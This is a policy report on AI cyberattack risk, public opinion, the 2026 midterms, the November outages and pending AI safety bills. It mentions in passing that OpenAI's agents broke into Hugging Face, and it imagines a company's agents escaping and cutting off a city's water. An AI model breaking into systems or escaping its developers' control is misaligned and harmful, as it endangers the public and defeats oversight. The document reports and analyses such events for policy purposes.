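No independent group seems to have published a probability for an AI cyberattack of this size by October 2027. The closest estimates come from a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported in July. In it, 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm, if people tried to reduce the risk. Without those efforts, the chances rose above 20 percent.

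A 12 percent chance spread evenly up to the end of 2030 is roughly 3 percent a year. But the study counted only events that killed more than a million people or did over $100 billion in damage. The American economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so a day of lost output from a million Americans would be about $250 million, or one four-hundredth of the study's threshold. The event the planners had in mind could be far smaller than those the study counted, so it should be considerably more likely.

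Companies with a direct interest in the subject have also issued warnings. In March, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signers sell security products, though they would also be embarrassed if their customers suffered a disaster.

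The March warning has been moderately accurate. The South Korean campaign was large in the number of banks it reached, but not in the damage it did. Such a warning is also hard to score because it may prevent attacks by leading people to protect themselves.

### Why the insiders could all be wrong together

The insiders get early access to new models, and Axios noted in September that they also see early training data on future models months in advance. This helps them judge what an attacker's tools will be able to do. It helps them much less in judging how well a water company protects its pumps, or whether the people with the best tools want to cut off anyone's water. Someone who runs a power grid might know more about those last two questions.

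A belief can also look more common than it is if the people who hold it are more likely to talk to reporters. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 expect a disaster within a year. If one in four of the worried employees talks to a reporter, but only one in 20 of the others does, the reporter hears from 25 worried employees and 45 others. More than a third of the sources expect a disaster, although only a tenth of the staff do. Axios could truthfully write that "many" insiders held this view whether the share of staff was a third or a tenth.

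Colleagues also share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If *n* people make equally good estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 24 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent estimates. Another hundred colleagues from the same building would add hardly any information, but a few people from insurance companies or power utilities might add a lot. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but people who read the same internal test results and discuss them with each other probably make many of the same mistakes.

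Suppose that, before AI agents, a cyberattack cut off a million people from an essential service for a day about once every five years somewhere in the world. That frequency is a guess, but it gives about an 18 percent chance of such an attack in any one year. For the insiders to be right, attacks of this size would have to become about three and a half times as frequent, which would make one more likely than not within a year, and AI would have to play the main part in all of them.

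If these attacks stayed as frequent and AI played the main part in half of them, the chance would be about 10 percent. If they became twice as frequent and AI played the main part in all of them, it would be about 33 percent. That range seems more reasonable than the insiders' expectation, given how little physical disruption AI attacks had caused by late October. It could be too low if many more people learn to do what the South Korean attacker did and some of them want to break things rather than steal.

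## Would the public revolt? Polls, the midterm elections and the November outages

The planners assume that the public would react to a disaster with a "revolt". That could mean votes against politicians who protect the industry, street protests, boycotts of AI products, demands for new laws, or violence against companies and their staff.

Curi's report supports only two of these, votes and demands for laws. She did not mention protests, boycotts or violence. But a hostile Congress can do more lasting harm to an AI company than a protest outside its office.

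Some opposition is already visible. In March, protesters calling for a pause rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to xAI's office, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, according to a count by the tracker Data Center Watch cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

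A mass boycott seems less likely, because many people keep using products they disapprove of. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

### What Americans thought before the election

Some pollsters asked about data centers, others about the dangers of AI, and a few about slowing it down, so the results don't combine into a single measure of hostility to AI. Someone who opposes a nearby data center because of the noise may never have thought about superintelligence.

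#### Data centers

Seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it, according to Gallup figures that Jones (2026) published in May in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In an October CNBC poll, 63 percent of voters did not want one nearby and 13 percent did. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one, according to figures quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

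These opinions can change quickly, in either direction, because many people hold them without knowing much about data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few Americans claimed to know a lot about them. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found in September that views had worsened since January but many people were still unsure.

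#### The dangers of AI

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online from 17 to 20 September, shortly after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Seventy-three percent said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The "new high" was the 39 percent who thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so that increase could easily be chance.

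Only 11 percent saw a positive impact, which leaves about half the sample unsure or not answering. In the ABC poll a month later, nearly everyone picked a side, but only 17 percent called AI "extremely" bad for society. So much of the public seems to have no firm opinion or to lean only mildly against AI. A disaster could change many of these people's minds.

In the ABC poll, 73 percent of respondents, including majorities in every partisan group, also saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Most Americans therefore already see a serious danger in the kind of disaster the planners think most likely.

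Giella wrote that about two in three Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though she didn't give the poll's date or sample size. This seems to show much more fear of extinction, but the two results are compatible, because many people who think the risk is moderate would not call it high.

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called its risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

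#### Slowing down, pausing and banning

People can fear AI without supporting a pause. In early October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September, Americans want "to slow development but not stop it", which is closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders'.

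Two surveys from 2025 asked about a pause more directly. The polling firm Verasight published the exact wording of its question in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The other is from the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that organized a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
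| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CNBC, October 2026, quoted by Political Wire | MAGA supporters only | Keep developing AI while Congress works on regulations, or pause? | 55% keep developing, 27% pause |
| Verasight, July and August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist? | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
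| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Adults | Support an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe? | Just under two-thirds support it |

The wording probably explains some of the difference between these results. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause and mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. CNBC offered an alternative that also included regulation, which must have attracted people who wanted some action but nothing drastic. The MAGA supporters in the table are also among the voters least likely to want a pause. The advocacy group's figure is nearly the same as Verasight's but deserves more caution, because the group has campaigned for the policy it asked about.

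Both 2025 surveys also predate the Hugging Face break-in, so support for a pause may have grown since. But Verasight asked only about systems that outperform humans at most tasks, while Sanders' pause would cover any model above his bill's computing threshold. No major pollster seems to have asked Americans about a permanent ban on superintelligence, or about prison terms for people who build it. The polls are good evidence that the public wants AI to slow down, but much weaker evidence that it wants Sanders' bill.

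### What the midterms showed

On 3 November Democrats won both the House and the Senate, as the planners had assumed. Voters also approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, according to Giella, who called local opposition a "major driver" of votes. Sanders later called the result "an unmistakable message".

Nearly all the ballot measures against data centers passed, which strongly suggests that the people who tell pollsters they oppose data centers care enough to vote on the issue. The places that held these votes were probably not typical, though, since someone there had to care enough to put a measure on the ballot.

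It is much less clear that AI decided who controls Congress. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, conducted from 29 October to 2 November. Among registered voters, 48 percent named the cost of living as the top issue in deciding their vote, 26 percent named democratic norms, and 13 percent named immigration. Among people who had voted or planned to, 48 percent saw their ballot as a vote against Trump and 25 percent as a vote for him. Those numbers can explain a Democratic victory without AI. In another pre-election poll, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

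In the Reuters poll, 42 percent of registered voters also said that limiting data center construction was "very important or the most important issue". This can't be compared directly with the 48 percent who named the cost of living as their top issue, because a voter can call many issues very important. For example, 38 percent gave that answer about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports.

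Data centers also did not clearly divide the parties. Lichtenberg noted that over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict data center development. If candidates of both parties promise to limit data centers, voters who care about the issue have less reason to switch parties.

#### Electricity bills or fear of catastrophe

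Most of the evidence suggests that voters on data centers were thinking about their own communities and bills rather than dangerous AI, so the votes are less useful to the planners for predicting a revolt. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, respondents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, apparently as reasons for opposing data centers, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cited, 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates.

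The timing supports this explanation. Three polling and research organizations found that opinion on data centers shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. That was months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation post reached more than 100 million views. Fear of rogue AI probably didn't start the opposition, though it may have strengthened it later. Fuel prices surged after the war with Iran began in February, which may have made people more sensitive to anything that could raise their energy bills.

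In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, while one-third saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Even if everyone in the second group also opposed data centers, at least about half of the opponents must have had a reason other than fear of extinction.

For some opponents, that reason may have been jobs or hacking rather than electricity, and far more people considered hacking a high risk. Others were worried about the environment. In September, the AP article *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) described a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered.

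Voters can support AI development and still oppose data centers. According to CNBC's figures, most MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but more of them opposed a nearby data center than supported one. A company that promised to pay for its own power plants might win some of them over without making its models any safer. Conversely, a voter who doesn't mind data centers might still demand a pause after a cyberattack.

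### The November outages

Nine days after the election, Americans began to lose some of the services the planners had worried about. The outages were a chance to see whom people blame when essential systems fail, though they were not the disaster Axios had described.

Microsoft's email and messaging services failed around the world on Thursday, 12 November, and the disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States. On Monday, 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had trouble with online banking and payments for hours, and customers of three other large banks reported delays in transactions involving Chase (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, lost its internal network for classified communications that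 week. Apple and United Airlines also had outages.

The stop on flights did the most visible damage. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's question-and-answer page *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., but airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026). If the average canceled flight had about 80 passengers, that would be roughly a million people. But the stop lasted less than five hours, and nobody lost power, water or the internet because of it.

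#### How the explanation changed

Officials initially blamed the flight stoppage on a communications problem but gave different accounts of its size. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described an issue affecting "all" of the centers that direct planes between airports, according to Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*. The FAA first said "multiple" centers were affected and later put the number at 17 of 22.

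Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin brought AI into the official discussion on Fox News on Monday night. "I believe that it's the SI," Mullin said, meaning "super intelligence", or AI in general. He cited a technology industry contact, whom he would not name, with a theory that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems that can't keep up.

In the same interview, Mullin said "with 98% certainty, we're not seeing a cyber attack". AI could still contribute to an outage without anybody attacking, so he wasn't necessarily backing down. Some readers would have missed this distinction because Fortune, in one headline for Lichtenberg's article, described their bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". On Tuesday, Mullin told reporters that people were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems".

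The affected organizations gave more ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed a software bug it had introduced in July, along with heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents. Chase also blamed a bug, and an FBI official traced its outage to software the bank had released that Monday. The FAA said its network had received roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made old telecommunications equipment unstable. A modern web server could easily handle that load. Investigators identified two possible sources of the connection attempts, including a radio site in Arkansas where workers were installing routers.

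By Wednesday, Congress had heard an explanation that gave AI an indirect role. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which sources from Wall Street and the NSA blamed the outages on updates meant to protect systems against AI hackers. AI models had been finding so many security flaws that organizations were rushing to install patches. According to a congressional official, they were pushing through more at once "than the system was designed for". Tangermann's headline overstates AI's role, since on this account people brought the systems down while trying to protect them.

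The White House gave a similar account that day but left out AI. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organizations were taking systems offline to patch them and that some of the systems hadn't restarted properly. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" tying the incidents to hackers, criminals or a foreign government. On 19 November the White House published an interview in which Trump called the outages "individual events".

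Hurried patching probably explains some of the outages better than others. It could explain the one at Chase, whose new software may have included security fixes. It explains Microsoft's less well, because the bug dated from July, although the company didn't say what had caused the extra traffic. The FAA was installing routers, which may have been routine modernization, and as of 17 November the agency and its contractor L3Harris were still looking for the root cause.

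Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, doubted that the public was getting "full candor". Companies do have reason to be careful, since confirming an attack could bring lawsuits. But admitting to a bad software release is embarrassing too, and a company that wanted to protect its reputation might prefer to blame an unstoppable AI. Until outside investigators examine the records, ordinary failures made worse by old equipment and rushed repairs seem the most likely explanation.

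#### Who took the blame

The public response to the outages was mild compared with what the planners had feared. There seem to have been no large protests against AI companies and no major boycott. Giella wrote that public sentiment toward AI had dipped after the midterms, but she gave no polling figures to show the size of the dip or whether the outages caused it. Measuring their effect would have required asking people the same questions just before and just after 12 November.

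Most of the political reaction was about the government's defenses. The White House dismissed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and appointed Kirsten Davies as acting director, EconoTimes reported. The dismissal came after the outages, but the timing alone doesn't prove it was a punishment for them. Members of Congress asked Trump to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era panel that could investigate the outages. Sanders used the outages to argue for a pause, but other lawmakers mainly asked for an investigation.

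Curi had predicted this kind of blame game, but AI companies were not its main targets. When the cause is indirect, people can blame many others. A customer who can't reach her bank will probably blame the bank first, and the bank can blame a software supplier or an aging machine. By the time someone explains that the outage was caused by a patch for a flaw an AI model found, service is back and most customers have stopped listening.

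People can also interpret a disputed cause to suit almost any view of AI they already hold. Marcus, who had warned about such failures for years, told Fortune that he shared the "intuition" of Mullin's contact. If the account given to Congress is right, supporters of a pause could argue that AI is finding flaws faster than institutions can safely fix them, while opponents could answer that defenders need better AI and more practice at installing patches.

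#### What a deliberate attack would change

A deadly attack could produce a very different reaction. Officials reported no deaths from the outages, and most services returned within a day. The planners imagine people losing power or water, perhaps for much longer. People may soon get over a missed flight, but those whose relatives died because a hospital lost power might campaign for new laws for years.

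The outages began after the midterms, so voters had no national election in which to respond. They could still call their representatives, but politicians who had just won their seats had less reason to fear voters than those about to face an election.

Even an attack with many deaths might not turn people against the AI companies or the president. After the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's Gallup approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent in about two weeks. If a foreign government used AI to black out an American city, many voters might rally behind Trump and want the United States to build stronger AI. Curi's prediction that the president would suffer is plausible over a longer period but far from certain in the first weeks.

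A revolt against the companies seems more likely after a loss of control than after misuse. When a person or a government carries out an attack, the public has someone else to blame, and the company can present itself as another victim or as part of the defense. If a company's own AI agents escaped and cut off a city's water, there would be no outside attacker to share the blame, and many people would remember that the company's leaders had warned them about this and kept building.

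## How disasters have changed US law, and what Congress has ready

The companies' planners reportedly expect Congress to pass AI laws only after a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025 that the head of a leading AI company had privately told him governments would not regulate AI until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine. According to Russell, the executive saw such a disaster as the best case because the alternative was much worse.

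Russell did not name the executive, so outsiders can't check the account. Believing that governments won't act also gives an AI executive an excuse to carry on. But other leaders seem to have had Chernobyl in mind too. In *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Tangermann cited an Economist report that AI chiefs feared a disaster would turn the public against their technology. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, compared the danger to the Hindenburg fire of 1937, which he said had destroyed interest in airships.

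The executive Russell described expected a disaster to bring rules, while Wooldridge thought one could put an end to the technology. Chernobyl did neither in the United States, where regulators decided that American reactors were different enough to need few immediate changes. An AI disaster in another country might have just as little effect on Congress.

### Why finished proposals have an advantage

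The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress suddenly takes up ideas it has ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that three processes run largely independently of one another:

- **Problems:** officials notice that something is wrong, because of new statistics, complaints or a disaster.
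- **Policies:** specialists draft and criticize proposals, often long before anyone in power is interested.
- **Politics:** elections and changes in the public mood alter what those in power will support.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to connect a problem, a policy proposal and political support. It usually closes quickly, because the public loses interest or officials feel they have done enough. A workable law takes much longer to write, since drafters must settle definitions, estimate costs and win over people who could block it. Someone who already has a finished bill can present it as the answer to the new problem, even if they wrote it for an older one. Such a bill has usually survived years of criticism from other specialists.

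On Kingdon's account, January 2027 is a policy window even without a disaster, because control of Congress changes hands.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates that harm on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time, which gives officials and industry no head start in deciding how to describe what happened.

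Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster does little to change policy unless organized people are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill liability for about 14 years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

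An AI attack that blacked out a city would easily meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The November outages were a weaker one because their victims were scattered and officials disagreed about the cause. The July break-in at Hugging Face hurt few people but showed that much greater harm was possible, and two House members introduced a bill within days of OpenAI's admission. These theories are better at explaining laws than predicting them, because a policy window is much easier to recognize after a law has passed.

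### Five disasters and the laws that followed

| Event | Main law | Time to law | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | Emergency planning rules in a bill authorizing the nuclear regulator's budget | 15 months | Congressional committees |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Justice Department, partly from older requests |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Bank rescue | 18 days | Treasury, then congressional leaders |
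| The same | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Treasury and congressional committees |
| COVID-19 national emergency, March 2020 | CARES Act | 14 days | Senate Republicans, then negotiators from both parties |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | No major safety law | None | A House bill died in the Senate |

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did more in response than Congress did. For most of a year it issued no operating licenses for new reactors, and it then imposed many new requirements, including better training for operators. It also adopted emergency zones reaching about 10 and 50 miles from each plant, which a federal task force had proposed three months before the accident. Representative Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a six-month moratorium on construction permits,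 but the House voted it down. American reactors later ran more safely and reliably. Critics blame the new requirements for higher costs, although utilities had begun canceling reactors before the accident.

The PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, is the clearest example of officials using an old proposal to address a new problem. The Justice Department included wiretapping powers similar to some that Congress had refused the Clinton administration in 1996. The House passed the final bill the day after its introduction. The government later used one section to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal privacy board could not find one case in which that program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

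In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury officials wrote a contingency plan called "Break the Glass" for rescuing banks. The Treasury's first request to Congress was three pages long. The House rejected a longer version, stock prices plunged, and the House approved a revised bill four days later. Most economists think the rescue helped stop the panic. It eventually cost about $31 billion, far less than the $700 billion Congress authorized.

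New rules for the banks took much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act created a consumer protection agency that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007. Banks now hold more capital, but in 2018 Congress loosened the rules for midsize banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief, partly by expanding existing programs. It kept many households out of poverty but wasted a lot of money. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent of the money lent to businesses through its Paycheck Protection Program went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Congress did not pass a substantial law to prepare for the next pandemic until December 2022, as part of a large spending bill.

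The Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The House passed a drilling safety bill that summer, but the Senate never voted on it. Engineers capped the well in July, and by the time Republicans won the House in November, the chance to pass a law had largely gone. In 2012, former members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D for its response. The executive branch had acted faster. It suspended deepwater drilling within weeks, replaced the order after a judge blocked it, and lifted the suspension in October 2010.

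#### Whether 2008 and COVID-19 support the aide's argument

The Democratic aide who spoke to Curi was right that the parties cooperated in both the financial crisis and the pandemic, at least on relief. In 2008 a Democratic Congress passed the bank rescue for a Republican president, and Washington will have the same division of power in January. In 2020 the Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, and Trump signed it.

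But the aide's examples are much weaker evidence that the parties would agree to regulate an industry. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final Dodd-Frank Act. In all these cases, the quick laws gave the executive branch money or powers it wanted, while laws that restrained a powerful industry took more than a year or failed. Five disasters are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a law moves faster when the president asks for it.

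After an AI disaster, Congress would probably pass aid for the victims, money for cyber defense or new emergency powers before any pause. Nuclear and drilling regulators could impose pauses without Congress because companies already needed their permission to operate. No federal agency licenses AI models, so a president who wanted a pause would have to interpret some other power broadly or ask Congress for a new law.

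### Legislating before a disaster or after one

Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the chamber's leaders on 16 September. They asked Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

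Lawmakers who act early have time to hear from critics and correct mistakes. The law professor Roberta Romano has argued that financial laws passed in a crisis are often bad, because legislators adopt whatever proposals are available without asking whether they address the cause. Her main example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Another law professor, John Coffee, answered that a crisis may be the only time when the public is attentive enough to overcome an industry's lobbying, in which case waiting for a calmer moment would often mean getting no law.

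Congress has sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a system to compensate victims of nuclear accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, that system let insurers quickly pay the living expenses of families who had left their homes. In 1998 Congress made it easier for companies to share information about the year 2000 computer bug. These laws show that a government can act without a catastrophe, though the nuclear industry wanted the 1957 act, which limited its liability, and everyone knew when the computer bug would strike.

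Congress gains little by waiting to create a duty to report dangerous incidents. Such a duty would be useful whether the next disaster came from a criminal or a rogue AI agent, and it could reveal problems before anyone died. Emergency powers are more dangerous to write in a hurry, as the PATRIOT Act showed. If Congress does pass them after an attack, it can at least give them an expiration date, as it did with some sections of that act, so that it has to review them.

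### What lawmakers have drafted

When bills lapse in January, their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress. Several AI bills are further along than anything Congress had for banks in September 2008, although the text of the most ambitious one is still changing.

#### The kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Giella wrote that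 the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence would also have authority to intervene.

According to Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the government could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. It is unclear whether this includes misuse, such as a criminal using one of Anthropic's models to rob a bank. Under a literal reading it might, because Anthropic would not have intended the robbery. But a company could argue that a model obeying a criminal was still under control.

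Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The November outages show how hard it could be to decide when a shutdown is justified. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin might have ordered one while he still suspected AI, and organizations could have lost the models they were using to find security flaws.

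A switch also helps only once someone knows there is a problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July break-in. A developer's switch cannot stop an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. So the bill would work best when the developer has noticed the problem and still controls the agent, which is probably not the most dangerous case.

Giella said Bill Gates wanted mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, but IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns an AI 'Kill Switch' Won't Be Enough* (2026) reported that he wanted monitoring and safeguards alongside one. The second position is easier to defend, because a company that detects a rogue agent still needs a way to stop it.

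Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a milder version in which companies, not the government, would control the switch. In September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it failed. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Lieu, who will lead the House Democratic caucus, is more hopeful and wants shutdown powers passed before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

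#### Incident reporting, testing and liability

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest safety rules of the bipartisan bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which suggests that the bill would override some state laws.

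The bill fits Kingdon's account well. Its sponsors drew it from an earlier and wider draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing models (Kelley, August 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update may show more of what Democrats want now that they have won, but it could also lose them Republican support.

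A duty to report incidents would fill the gap that OpenAI's Dean Ball complained about in September. It would do more good if it also required companies to search their records, as Anthropic did over the summer, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has separately urged Congress to pass an AI Incident Reporting Act, Giella wrote.

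A law passed soon after a disaster may still change little for years. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. Ten months later, as part of a government spending bill, Congress passed a requirement that operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. But the requirement could not take effect until the responsible agency finished detailed regulations, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline.

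According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, Trahan will also push in the new Congress for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act harmfully.

Liability could still prevent some accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Today, a company might argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do, and a clear rule would weaken that defense. Liability would work less well for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay more than it has, and victims of a regional blackout might lose far more than the company is worth.

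Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have a narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Giella reported that it would direct the government's standards institute to develop ways to track AI agents and identify who built and operates them. That could help investigators after an attack, but only if the attacker's agents followed the standards.

Democrats may not agree on which of these bills to pass first. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. The Sanders-Casar bill has since widened the range of proposals. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has named electricity costs from data centers among his priorities. On 20 November, when one senator proposed a select committee on AI,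 Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up safeguards quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

#### Questions the companies may have to answer

Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and any unintended behavior by their AI tools, Claims Journal reported. The companies could decline because Democrats, as the minority, could not issue subpoenas on their own.

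From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel documents and testimony. Casar has already called for AI executives to testify under oath. A chair could ask Altman and Amodei whether they expect a catastrophic event within a year, and what their companies have rehearsed. Their answers would be much better evidence than anonymous remarks to a reporter. Hearings can also help a law pass later by establishing, before a disaster, what a company knew and which safeguards it chose not to adopt.

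### The votes needed to override a veto

Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If all Democrats and the independents who side with them vote to override, Republicans would have to supply the remaining votes.

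Democrats need 218 seats to control the House and 51 to control the Senate, where Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. The table compares those minimum majorities with somewhat larger ones.

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 218 (minimum) | 72 | 33% |
| House | 235 | 55 | 28% |
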